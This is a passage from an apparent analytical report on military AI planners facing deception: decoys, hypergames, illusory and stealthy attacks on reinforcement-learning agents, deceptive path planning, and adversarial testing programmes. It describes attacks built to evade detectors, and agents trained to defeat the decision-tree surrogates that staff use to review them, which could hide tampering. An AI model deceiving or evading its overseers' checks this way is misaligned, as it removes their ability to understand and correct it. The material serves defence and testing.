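Decoys therefore divert an informed convoy only if the enemy uses them on fewer than a third of clear missions. Above that rate, the convoy does better by ignoring alarms and always taking the short road, which earns 7. Decoys can reduce what an informed convoy earns by at most 1.62, which is the whole benefit of having the sensor. A convoy that keeps obeying alarms can lose three times as much.

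A planner cannot work out from the number of alarms alone how often the enemy uses decoys. If the enemy uses decoys on half of the clear missions, alarms arrive on 58.5 per cent of missions. They would arrive just as often if the enemy used no decoys and set ambushes on 61 per cent of missions. The chance of an ambush after an alarm is 15 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out what was on the road.

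### Concealment

An enemy can also hide its troops so that the sensor gives no alarm. Suppose intelligence reports put the chance of an ambush at 0.3, and camouflage cuts the sensor's detection rate from 90 to 30 per cent. In 1,000 missions, the sensor misses 210 of the 300 ambushes and gives no alarm on 630 of the 700 missions without one. The chance of an ambush when there is no alarm is therefore 210 in 840, or 25 per cent, and the convoy should take the long road.

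A planner unaware of the camouflage assumes that the sensor misses only 30 ambushes. It calculates a 4.5 per cent chance of an ambush and sends the convoy down the short road. It expects to earn 8.64 there but earns 2.5 on average, while the long road would have earned 4.

Camouflage would not have changed the right decision at the original ambush rate of 0.1. If the sensor stayed silent, the chance of an ambush would be about 8 per cent, still low enough to take the short road. Concealment is most dangerous when the planner already has reason to expect an attack and relies on the sensor to rule it out.

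### Beliefs about the opponent

A planner facing an unknown enemy can treat the enemy's habits as part of the hidden state in a partially observed Markov decision process. Suppose the convoy planner thinks the enemy is equally likely to never use decoys or to use them on half of the clear missions. After the first alarm, the chance of ambush is 24 per cent, so the convoy goes the long way. But alarms are more common with the deceptive enemy, so the planner also becomes more confident that it faces one. If there is another alarm on the next mission, the chance of ambush is only 18 per cent, so the convoy takes the short road.

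An enemy that understands this can fake one alarm on the first mission and set a real ambush on the second, when the convoy will disregard the sensor. The calculation went wrong because it assumed the enemy's habits were fixed. A planner can instead model an enemy that reasons about the planner, and that enemy may expect the planner to reason about it in turn, and so on. Each added level makes the calculation much larger, and the designer has to guess how many levels the enemy uses.

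*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) applies beliefs of this kind to an uncrewed aircraft that moves between surveillance sites. Each site has one of several "threat prototypes", such as a radar that transmits continuously or one that switches on and off. The planner first prepares for the worst prototype at every site. After each observation, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, discards prototypes that have become improbable, and settles on one once it is probable enough. The planner calculates its plan from these models instead of learning it by trial and error.

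In the basic experiment, the aircraft had 12 sites, three possible prototypes and four ways of using its sensors. The table gives averages over 100 simulated missions of 2,000 steps each. An exposure means the threat detected or otherwise compromised the aircraft.

| Planner | Reward for information | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows down the threats and prepares for the worst that remains | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
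| Trusts the most probable threat | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Always prepares for the worst of all three | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The total reward also includes a bonus for visiting neglected sites, so it can exceed the reward for information. The planner that trusted its best guess gathered the most information but exposed the aircraft six times as often as the adaptive planner. The planner that was always cautious also did badly, because it always used the same sensing mode and never learned which one was safest at each site. The adaptive planner also had the highest total reward in a second experiment with less regular threats, and on networks of up to 40 sites.

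This is good evidence for learning about threats that do not change, but much weaker evidence about deception, because the threats in the model make no decisions. The planner's guarantee also requires the true threat to be among its remaining prototypes, and the planner never restores one it has discarded. If three prototypes start out equally likely, four observations that are each three times as likely under one prototype as under either of the others raise its probability to about 98 per cent. An enemy that could fake four such observations might make the planner settle on the wrong prototype for the rest of the mission.

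### Signalling games

A signalling game treats the enemy as a decision-maker. The sender knows something that the receiver does not and chooses a signal, and the receiver sees the signal and acts. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule given the sender's strategy.

Suppose the enemy gains whatever the convoy loses, but loses 2.7 points for each decoy it uses. In equilibrium, the enemy uses decoys on a third of clear missions, and the convoy obeys half of all alarms. When the enemy uses decoys this often, both roads are worth 4 points to the convoy after an alarm, so it is willing to vary its choice. A decoy raises the chance of an alarm from 10 to 100 per cent, and the convoy loses 6 points each time it diverts. With half of all alarms obeyed, a decoy gains the enemy 0.9 × 6 × 0.5 = 2.7 points, the same amount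 it loses by using one.

If decoys became five times cheaper, the enemy would still use them on a third of clear missions, but the convoy would obey only one alarm in ten. If the planner kept obeying alarms at the old rate, the enemy would have a reason to use decoys on every clear mission.

These results depend on both sides knowing the ambush rate, the sensor's accuracy and each other's costs. Real opponents may misjudge any of them. Many signalling games also have several equilibria, and the theory does not always predict which one the players will reach.

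In larger problems, a computer has to search for the strategies. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) does this for a road network. The attacker falsifies the travel times sent to vehicles for each road, and a detector that receives the same false times decides whether to raise an alarm. The detector loses points for vehicles that are still on the road and for false alarms, so it cannot succeed by always raising the alarm. Both sides train with PSRO, the method that builds a pool of opponents. A military version would also have to penalize disregarding a true report.

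### Hypergames

In a hypergame, each player has its own view of the game and may not know about some of the other's options, whereas both players in a signalling game know what moves are possible. Suppose the enemy always has one ambush party, and the convoy planner believes it can reach only the short road. The convoy takes the long road every time, expecting to score 4. If the party can in fact reach the long road, the convoy scores −26. A convoy that knew both roads were dangerous could choose between them by coin toss and average −8. The planner's false view of the game therefore gains the enemy 18 points per mission for as long as it lasts.

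Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, call this difference the value of action deception. They work out when a deceiver should use an option hidden from its opponent. Using it early may waste the surprise, because the opponent could notice its mistake and adapt. Before using it, the deceiver can act in ways that maintain the opponent's false view and draw it into a bad position. They prove that their method maximises a lower bound on the value of the deception, without assuming that they can predict how the opponent will adapt. They demonstrate the method on a robot movement problem inspired by football.

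A defender could run the same calculation to find out which unknown enemy capability would hurt most, and gather intelligence on that one first. But a planner cannot assign a value or a probability to a capability that nobody has thought to include in its model, so hypergames are more useful for explaining surprise than for preventing it.

### Acts and claims

*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planner should separate actions that change the world from reports that only claim a change. It illustrates this with the party game Mafia, in which players have secret roles and vote to eliminate one another. Claiming to be the Detective does not make a player the Detective. A program that learns only from correlations may classify such claims as true because players who made them were often honest. A causal model instead represents the claim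 as one that players in several roles have a motive to make.

Their framework, the Adversarial Causal Decision Network, starts with a diagram of which variables affect which. It then marks what each side can investigate, change and misrepresent, and which outcomes it wants. In the convoy problem, moving the ambush party is an act because it changes whether the road is safe. Parking a decoy is misinformation because it doesn't change whether the road is safe, but the next side to investigate sees a false value.

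Adversarial Causal Expectimax Search chooses a move by building a tree of what each side could do in turn, averaging over uncertain results, and picking the action with the best expected outcome. It keeps a separate record of what each side knows. A decoy changes only the convoy's record. But if the ambush party moves, earlier observations of anything that depends on its position no longer count, and the convoy may have to scout again. The search can also handle opponents with goals other than defeating the planner, such as the Jester in Mafia, who wins by being voted out.

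Fritzen and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether their method works better than reinforcement learning. The tree also grows exponentially. With ten options per turn, looking six turns ahead means considering a million sequences, and looking twelve turns ahead means a trillion. They suggest limiting the depth of the search and using it for broad decisions, such as whether to bluff. Their definition of misinformation is also crude, because the false value always fools whoever investigates, while real decoys sometimes fail. The method also needs someone to draw the right diagram, and an enemy could exploit a cause that the diagram leaves out.

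The causal approach is useful because it lets a planner consider, before acting on a report, what else would have produced the same report and what the enemy would gain.

### False pictures that fit the data

Some attacks leave nothing unusual in the observations. An attacker who controls every sensor reading and knows where the ambushes are can cut the convoy's average score from 8.62 to 1.6 by always reporting the opposite of the truth. But alarms would then occur on 90 per cent of missions instead of 18 per cent, and anyone counting them would notice.

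A more careful attacker hides every ambush and raises a false alarm on one clear mission in five. Alarms still occur on 18 per cent of missions, so no test of the readings can reveal why the convoy's average falls to 5.92.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, gave this idea a general form. The attacker minimises the victim's expected return, subject to

KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) ≤ ε

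Here ρ is the probability of each possible sequence of observations and actions in normal operation, and ρ′ is the corresponding probability under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how easily a detector could use data to tell the two apart. When it is zero, each sequence is equally likely with and without the attack, so even a perfect detector can only guess.

An adversary can build such an attack by inventing a plausible starting situation and then simulating what would follow from the victim's actions. The victim sees a false but consistent world that responds normally to everything it does.

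Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. They gave the victim a detector tuned to raise false alarms 3 per cent of the time. It caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time but seldom caught the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the earlier attacks easily, but they called illusory attacks suspicious about as often as normal runs. A sample of ten is too small to rule out a modest difference.

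Robust training did not solve the problem either. Adding random noise improved the victims' performance under attack by 61 per cent on average when the changes to the observations were small, and training against an attacker improved it by 10 per cent. When the changes were four times as large, the improvements were only 15 and 8 per cent. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough, and call for protection in the hardware and wider system.

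To do this, the attacker must be able to simulate the victim's environment and control everything the victim could use to check its observations. In the convoy example, the false readings would look normal. But convoys on the short road would be ambushed about 12 per cent of the time instead of 1.2 per cent, and the attacker would have to hide those losses too.

An attacker with an imperfect model of the environment may also be detectable. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who watches a system, learns how it behaves, and then replaces its feedback with a simulation. The paper's detector checks whether the rewards and states the agent observes still fit Bellman's equation on average. If the simulation is wrong, a persistent deviation from the equation can appear.

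They prove that the detector can reliably catch the attack without false alarms if and only if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

where Φ is the smallest gap that the attacker's errors cause in any situation, and ε is now an upper limit on the error in the agent's own value estimates. With γ = 0.9 and estimates accurate to within 0.5, Φ must be more than 1.9. Put simply, the agent has to understand its environment better than the attacker does. The longer the attacker has watched, the longer the agent must have learned, in roughly fixed proportion. The guarantee also needs each situation to recur many times, which is realistic for a power plant but not for a planner that sends out a few convoys.

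### Independent sensors and scouts

A second sensor helps only if the enemy cannot fool both sensors in the same way. In the earlier example with decoys on half of the clear missions, the convoy could add a second sensor as accurate as the first. If the new sensor detects body heat and the decoys give off none, alarms from both sensors mean a 62 per cent chance of ambush, while an alarm from the first alone means 2 per cent. If every decoy triggers both sensors, two alarms mean only a 15 per cent chance, no better than one sensor alone.

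The convoy could also send a scout. The table shows the most a scout could be worth to the convoy, which is its value if it always discovers the truth.

| Situation | Believed chance of ambush | Expected score without a scout | Expected score with a free scout | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, no deception | 50% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Alarm, decoys on half of clear missions | 15% | 5.38 | 9.08 | 3.69 |
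| Silence, planner knows about the camouflage | 25% | 4 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Silence, planner does not know | 4.5% | 8.64 | 9.73 | 1.09 |

If sending a scout loses 2 points through delay, the planner should send one in all of the first three situations. In the last situation, the true chance of ambush is also 25 per cent, but the planner calculates that a scout is not worth the delay. When an enemy hides an ambush successfully, the planner has no apparent reason to look for it. Some scouting should therefore happen at random or on a schedule, and not only when the planner's estimate of the risk justifies it.

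A defender can also test its information by acting. Rani and Franceschetti describe watermarking, in which a controller adds small secret variations to its commands and checks whether the feedback reflects them. A recording of old feedback would not reflect them. Similarly, a commander could order a lorry to stop at a random moment and check whether the video feed shows it stopping. The test fails if the attacker can read the order and adjust the video in time.

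### Accounts from Ukraine and US special operations

Russia's use of decoy drones fits the signalling game fairly well. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes cheap unarmed drones with a lens that makes them look like armed ones on radar, and cites media reports that they made up half of the drones launched at Ukraine. Even defenders who know this have to respond, because a one-in-two chance of a real attack is high. If interceptors always hit, one costing $1 million is worth firing when an armed drone would do more than $2 million of damage. One Ukrainian interceptor drone costs $2,500, which lowers that threshold to $5,000. Cheap interceptors therefore reduce the harm from decoys even if defenders get no better at recognising decoys.

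Maurin also describes a deception he carried out near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025. His command post did not know whether Ukrainian or Russian troops held a trench. He pretended to be in it and called for help by radio, knowing the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, come out of a bunker and search the trench.

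A signalling game is little help in analysing such a one-off trick, because neither side had a known rate of fake calls to reason from. Partially observed planning explains why the call was worth making, since it yielded information. A hypergame describes the Russian soldiers' mistake, which was to treat the call as a report to check, apparently without considering that someone was watching to see whether they would.

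The episode also shows a drawback that the scouting table leaves out. Investigating a suspicious report was sensible, but it revealed who held the trench. If a planner sent a scout after every alarm, the enemy could use a few decoys to locate the scouts.

Neither example involved a learned planner. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, says he has proposed the effect of deception on automated classifiers but has not observed it. The soldiers' reaction also depended on what they believed and how they judged the risk. This supports the argument that anticipating an enemy takes models of human thinking as well as game theory. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) makes this argument, drawing on experience with CADET, a planning system for brigade-level ground battles.

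US special operations officials believe that the information environment has become less transparent and that AI will make this worse, according to Tucker's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). According to InternetUA's summary of that report, *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the US special operations commander, said that the contest is now over verifying data as well as collecting it. He also warned that hostile AI agents might enter military databases and change information unnoticed.

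Bradley's warning is closest to the illusory attack, because an intruder who can edit many records could make them consistent. Comparing two databases would not help if the intruder had changed both, but a scout's report could still expose the deception if it reached the commander by a route the intruder could not tamper with.

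## How can a planner's orders be protected from tampering and prediction?

A planner with accurate information can still fail if the enemy changes its order on the way to a convoy, or predicts it in time to lay an ambush. A cryptographic signature lets the drivers reject an order altered in transit. It does not help if an intruder is inside the computer that signs the orders, or has taken over the vehicle that carries them out. Researchers therefore also look for plans that can still work when some orders are wrong.

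### Training with a saboteur

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed a simple model of tampering. At each step, the unit carries out the planner's order with probability 1 − α and the attacker's with probability α:

executed(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α ν(a | s)

Here π is the planner's policy and ν is the attacker's. The planner looks for the policy that earns the most reward against the most harmful ν. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) treats the probability as an upper limit, so a designer needs only a cautious estimate of it.

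The value of a state under the best policy is then

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over a of Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of carrying out action a in state s. The planner has no influence over the steps the attacker controls, so it should still give the order with the highest Q. A convoy that makes only one choice would therefore choose the same road as before. In longer missions the choice can change, because Q now includes the harm that later interference could do.

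Suppose a planner must choose between two roads. The first runs beside a minefield and scores 10, but a wrong turn at any of five junctions ends the mission with a score of −50. The second scores 6, and wrong turns on it do no harm. If an attacker controls a fraction α of the orders, the first road's expected score is 60(1 − α)⁵ − 50, which is 7.1 when α is 1 per cent and 4.2 when it is 2 per cent. The planner should switch to the second road once α exceeds about 1.4 per cent.

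In a second version of the model, the attacker blends its order ā with the planner's order a, so the unit carries out (1 − α)a + αā. This suits numerical orders. If the planner orders a heading of 90 degrees, the attacker wants 180, and α is 0.1, the vehicle drives at 99 degrees. Tessler and colleagues compare the first version to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight. Only the second version can require a policy that acts at random.

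The researchers trained simulated robots alongside a learned attacker, usually updating the robot's policy several times for each update of the attacker's. On the one-legged Hopper, the first version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. In most tasks, both versions handled random wrong actions and changes in the robot's mass better than ordinary training did, and also scored higher when nothing went wrong. One reason may be that the attacker pushed the robot into situations it would not otherwise have explored. When the researchers kept the attacker from acting during training and only estimated its effect, the first version lost its advantage. It also did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, possibly because the attacker was too strong for the robot to learn the task.

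Later tests were less favourable. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* introduced a method that learns a second value function instead of training an attacker. This function assumes the most harmful small change to every later action, much as WocaR does for false observations. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with the better of the two 2019 versions.

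| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, strongest attack | 2019 method, no attack | 2019 method, strongest attack | Newer method, no attack | Newer method, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 719 | 705 | 56 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 740 | 2,616 | 1,070 | 4,725 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 621 | 2,865 | 806 | 3,618 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 2,941 | 1,461 | 676 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

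On Ant and HalfCheetah, the 2019 method cut the robot's normal score by about 85 per cent and also lowered its score under attack. Tessler and colleagues had reported gains in most of their tasks, so the method seems to depend heavily on its settings. The newer method had the best score in every column, but its robots still lost more than half their normal score under the strongest attack.

These models also leave out delay, although an attacker who holds up a correct order for an hour may do as much harm as one who changes it. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), which trains robots against weakened or exaggerated actions, notes that its method would need reformulating to handle actions that arrive late.

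### An attacker who hides among accidents

In the first model, the attacker takes control at random moments. A real intruder would probably wait for the most important order and try not to attract attention. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2020) of Duke University studied this kind of attacker in *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

A robot moves around a grid. On each turn the controller chooses a direction, and the attacker sees the choice and may replace it. The robot then moves in the final direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. This is a stochastic game, which extends a Markov decision process to two players. The attacker knows the controller's strategy and how its intrusion detector works. Because the robot sometimes slips on its own, a single wrong move does not reveal an attack.

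The controller's goal is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole sequences of events. The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". The task of visiting b, c, d and e in order without ever entering a danger zone, a, is

◇(b ∧ ◇(c ∧ ◇(d ∧ ◇e))) ∧ □¬a

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A program then derives the rewards from the formula. In AGAMOTTO, the rewards were set by hand, and squads could score well without fighting.

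The detector raises an alarm after two unexpected moves in a row, then detects any attack during the next two steps. Ordinary slips alone would set it off about once every 30 moves, so an alarm is not proof of an attack. The controller wins if it completes the task or catches the attacker. However, catching the attacker does little good if the robot is already in the danger zone. The rules therefore remove a detected attacker from the game but don't undo its last move, and the controller must still complete the task.

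To solve the game, the program turns the formula into an automaton that records how much of the task is done and how alert the detector is. It adds this record to the robot's position and applies minimax-Q, a two-player form of Q-learning. The method is model-free, meaning it learns from play without being given the probabilities. If the automaton is simple enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the method converges on the strategy with the best chance of success against a worst-case attacker.

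In the first case study, the robot had to keep travelling between two points and eventually remain inside a safe region. The shortest path crossed a single square, and that square and all its neighbours were safe. The learned strategy still took a much longer route, because two pushes in a row from that square would put the robot outside the safe region with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the robot kept using the shortest path, it would be pushed out sooner or later. The attacker did nothing in three of the first four squares on the robot's most likely path, because an early push would have used up the one unexpected move the attacker could make without risking an alarm.

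The second case study used the sequence of visits in the formula above. On one side of the grid, the robot had to pass within three moves of the danger zone. Three pushes in a row would succeed with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The first two would raise the alarm, and the attacker would make the third knowing that the detector would catch it. Planners therefore need to judge a convoy's distance from a minefield by how many wrong turns an intruder could cause before being stopped.

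The method is still far from ready for military planning. Training took 512,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each on a grid of only 63 squares. The controller also always knew the robot's true position, which a false navigation signal would hide. Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that their formula gives the controller an incentive to seek false alarms, because the attacker is unlikely to act while the detector is on high alert. A planner might learn to drive over rough ground to set off the detector. They reduce this incentive by giving less weight to distant rewards.

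### How an observer infers a destination

An enemy that cannot tamper with the orders may still be able to predict them. Suppose a convoy could be going to North Base or South Base, each 10 km from its depot. After 3 km, it is 7 km from North and 9 km from South. Its route so far fits the shortest trip to North, but would make a trip to South 2 km longer than necessary. An observer who expects drivers to avoid detours would conclude that North is more likely.

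One common formula for this is

P(G | path) = P(G) e^(−d(G)) / Σ P(G′) e^(−d(G′))

where P(G) is the probability the observer gave goal G at the start, and d(G) is the extra distance the path has added to the shortest trip there. If the bases started out equally likely, North now has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent, and the enemy has 7 km of warning. An observer who expected less efficient driving might divide the extra distance by 4, which would lower the figure to 62 per cent.

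An observer who has recorded many missions can use inverse reinforcement learning to search for a reward function that would explain the planner's behaviour. This can reveal the planner's priorities as well as where one convoy is going.

### Ambiguity, decoys and their cost

A planner can hide its goal by ambiguity, taking a route that fits several goals equally well. It can also exaggerate, by heading for a false goal first. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, studied ambiguity, which they measured by entropy:

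H = −Σ P(G | path) log₂ P(G | path)

With two bases, entropy is 1 when both are equally likely and about 0.53 when the observer is 88 per cent sure of one.

An earlier method trained a separate policy for each possible goal, then chose the most ambiguous action that still made progress. Each policy learned only about the direct route to its own goal, so the combined agent had not learned how to act when it took a path between those routes. Lewis and Miller's method, DEAM, trains the policies together while the agent behaves deceptively, so they learn about the places it will visit. When both methods learned without a model, DEAM's routes on grid maps were 1.1 times as long as the best direct route, compared with 1.6 times for the earlier method.

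They also tested the agents against a pirate that guessed the destination and tried to get there first. On the grid maps, the pirate caught an honest agent in 64.5 per cent of trials, DEAM in 54.0 per cent, and the earlier method in 79.5 per cent, so the earlier method did worse than no deception. Even DEAM sometimes made things worse by taking a detour that left the pirate less certain of the destination but still heading for it. In other cases the false goal lay on the pirate's way to the real one, so heading for the false goal did not delay the pirate.

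Whether a 10 per cent detour is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy is watching. Suppose a mission earns 10 points, a detour reduces that to 9, and capture takes away 30. If the pirate's capture rates applied whenever the enemy watched, deception would save 30 × (0.645 − 0.540) = 3.15 points on each watched mission. The detour would therefore be worthwhile if the enemy watched more than about a third of missions.

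A commander may prefer to control deception by setting a time limit. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, 2024) describes an agent that earns a bonus for misleading an observer but loses it if the agent misses a deadline set by the user. With 15 to 30 extra steps, the agent made larger or smaller detours towards a decoy. The team, which included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, trained the agent on six small grids and then ran it in a simulated forest it had not seen before. Unlike most earlier methods, it did not need retraining for each map.

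A system can deceive an attacker with very little loss of performance if low-value decoys do most of the deceiving. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of five agents, some real and some decoys. An attacker watched the network and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the real agents. They tested three aims: making the attacker choose any wrong agent, making it choose a particular decoy, and making a decoy look as important as a real agent. The system kept at least 98 per cent of its best possible reward in all three cases. Each decoy's rewards were only 1 per cent of a real agent's, so decoys could behave oddly with almost no effect on the total. A planner with one convoy and no decoys would have to sacrifice some of the convoy's own time to deceive an attacker.

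Kim and colleagues also proved upper limits on the loss of reward that grow in proportion to β, the weight given to deception, so a designer can choose β from the largest acceptable loss. Protection did not increase steadily with β. One test had one real agent and four decoys, and the deception was meant to make an attacker choose any of the decoys. The attacker, which used a neural network, found the real agent in all 100 runs when β was 0.3 or less, and in none when β was 0.4 or 0.5. At 0.9 it found the agent 42 times, about twice as often as it would by guessing.

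### Penalising predictability

An enemy may care less about the destination than about the planner's habits. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, trained agents to be hard to imitate. After each episode, a program fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to part of the agent's behaviour and tests how well it predicts the rest. This tree is the surrogate, a stand-in for an enemy analyst. The agent's final reward is

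[(1 − λ)R + λ(1 − 2A)] × (H − T)

where R is 1 for success and −1 for failure, A is the share of actions the tree predicted correctly, and λ is the weight given to concealment. H is the longest an episode can last and T is when it ended, so quick successes earn more.

The method was tested in a grid where an observer placed obstacles in the agent's way, and in a chase where a "minnow" had to get past a "shark". The weight λ that best balanced success and concealment was 0.8 in the grid and 0.5 in the chase. At 0.5, the minnow moved briefly towards the shark, then curved away and got past it. Higher weights tended to make agents erratic and less successful.

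The formula helps explain why. When λ is below 0.5, success always earns more than failure, however predictable the agent was. Above 0.5, an unpredictable failure can earn more than a predictable success. At 0.8, for example, the value in square brackets is −0.44 for a success that the tree predicted 90 per cent correctly, but +0.12 for a failure it predicted only 30 per cent correctly. A designer who puts the mission first should therefore be wary of the setting that looked best in the grid.

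Randomness only partly explains why the agents were hard to predict. Shymanski and colleagues added noise to an ordinary agent until it acted as randomly as the λ = 0.5 agent, but it was still easier to predict. This matters for planning because random movements waste time, while a well-chosen feint can also draw the enemy out of position.

### Friendly staff and better observers

Concealment can confuse friendly forces too. Shymanski and colleagues note that designers use simple surrogates, such as decision trees, to explain what a policy does. Training a planner to defeat these surrogates may therefore take a useful tool away from the staff who review its plans. It could also hide tampering, because if a planner often orders strange detours, staff will not be surprised by one that an intruder inserted.

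Neighbouring units also need to know where the convoy will be. If the planner only has to choose a road once, it can choose at random in advance and secretly send them the result, so the route is unpredictable only to the enemy. This is harder when the planner changes its route in response to events, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

The concealment may also fail against an observer its designers did not expect. Lewis and Miller assumed the observer did not know it was being deceived. The decision trees in SAD-RL were deliberately shallow, and the opponents did not learn. Shymanski and colleagues expect their agents to do better than ordinary ones against opponents that adapt, but have not tested this.

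An observer can learn to see through a feint, as in the two-base convoy example. If the convoy always drives 3 km towards the wrong base before turning, a new observer will be 88 per cent sure of the wrong destination, but one who has watched a few missions will know the right one as soon as the convoy sets off. If the convoy instead feints on a random half of its missions, even an observer who knows the policy cannot tell from the first 3 km where it is going. A feint makes the trip 12 km instead of 10, so feinting half the time makes the average trip 10 per cent longer. The observer is kept uncertain only for those first 3 km, after which the convoy has to head for its real destination.

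## How can a bad plan be caught before it is carried out?

Robust training and signed orders make bad plans rarer, but some will still reach a commander. Armed forces can test a planner before adopting it and check each plan before acting on it. These safeguards are much weaker against an enemy who has studied them.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong because nobody has tried the right attack. Suppose a checking program rejects any route past a bend where the enemy has ambushed a convoy before. If testers replay 100 old ambushes, the program will catch all 100. But an enemy who knows the rule will choose a new bend, and the program won't reject routes past it.

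A fair test therefore fixes the defence first, then lets the attacker study it and design an attack against it. The filter that cut a backdoor's success rate to 18 per cent failed this test once Rathbun and colleagues had seen what it did not remove. KataGo's defences also failed once attackers could study them and design attacks against them.

DARPA (2019) set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD's researchers built Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks and lets testers alter the scenarios (DARPA, 2021). They also published simple example defences, or "test dummies", for other researchers to study (DARPA, *GARD* page). The programme's manager said the aim was to help researchers avoid common mistakes that weaken their defences (ExecutiveGov, 2021).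 DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that DARPA had already passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. GARD's public dataset of physical attacks covers object detection, not planning.

### What military testers do now

US rules require operational testing of military AI. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. Two of the department's guidebooks cover testing during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends involving testers from the start and using formal methods, which check mathematically whether a system meets its specification, alongside physical tests. The 2025 guidebook for autonomous systems includes adversarial testing among its methods. NATO's 2021 AI strategy also commits the alliance, as a principle,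 to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life, but it does not set a test procedure.

The US military has had trouble putting adversarial testing of AI into practice. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, compared tests of AI security with the Pentagon's established cybersecurity tests. Cybersecurity testing ends with a full adversarial assessment, in which a team plays the enemy. For AI, he found only isolated searches for vulnerabilities, with no suitable test ranges and no guidelines for certifying such a team.

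The SABER programme, which Bastian managed at its launch, is meant to fill this gap. Its first exercise targets an autonomous ground vehicle and its second a drone. Each lasts nine months and includes four experiments, so the attackers can use what they learn in one to improve their methods for the next. The attackers start without passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the trained networks, according to DARPA's 2025 call for proposals. The call describes the damage in published laboratory attacks as an upper bound that attacks in the field may not reach.

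DARPA scores the attackers by

effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

Here P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle to 60 per cent of its normal speed, with T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights. The score is then 2. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40 per cent over each exercise. The attackers could achieve this by cutting T to 0.25 and C to 0.22, without slowing the vehicle any further. A rising score may therefore mean that attacks have become faster or less costly, which also matters to a defender, without doing more damage.

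SABER tests the perception systems of single vehicles and excludes language models. Improving the defences is not part of the programme, according to DARPA, although the attackers will share what they find. No results are public yet. The software company Kitware (2026) announced its SABER contract in May. If the 24-month schedule started around then, the first exercise would end in the first half of 2027.

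### How many clean missions are enough?

Suppose a commander will accept a planner that breaks a safety limit in at most 5 per cent of missions. If the true rate were exactly 5 per cent, the chance of 59 missions in a row without a violation would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

or just under 5 per cent. After 59 clean missions, the commander can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 5 per cent. Fifty-eight would not quite be enough. If one mission in the series breaks a limit, the number needed rises to 93. Showing that the rate is at most 1 per cent takes 299 clean missions, and 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

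Good planners can fail this test. One that breaks a limit in 1 per cent of missions has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 without a violation. Bad planners can also pass if the designers test enough of them. If they test 20 versions that each break a limit in 5 per cent of missions, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will complete 59 missions without a violation. The designers should therefore retest the version they choose on new missions.

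The calculation assumes that the test missions come from the same distribution as the real ones, but an adaptive enemy can make that assumption false. Suppose the enemy can deploy its forces in 20 ways, and the simulator uses each equally often. If the planner fails 80 per cent of the time against one deployment and never against the others, its average failure rate in testing is 4 per cent. An enemy who finds that deployment will use it every time, raising the failure rate to 80 per cent. Running more test missions would only make the 4 per cent estimate more precise.

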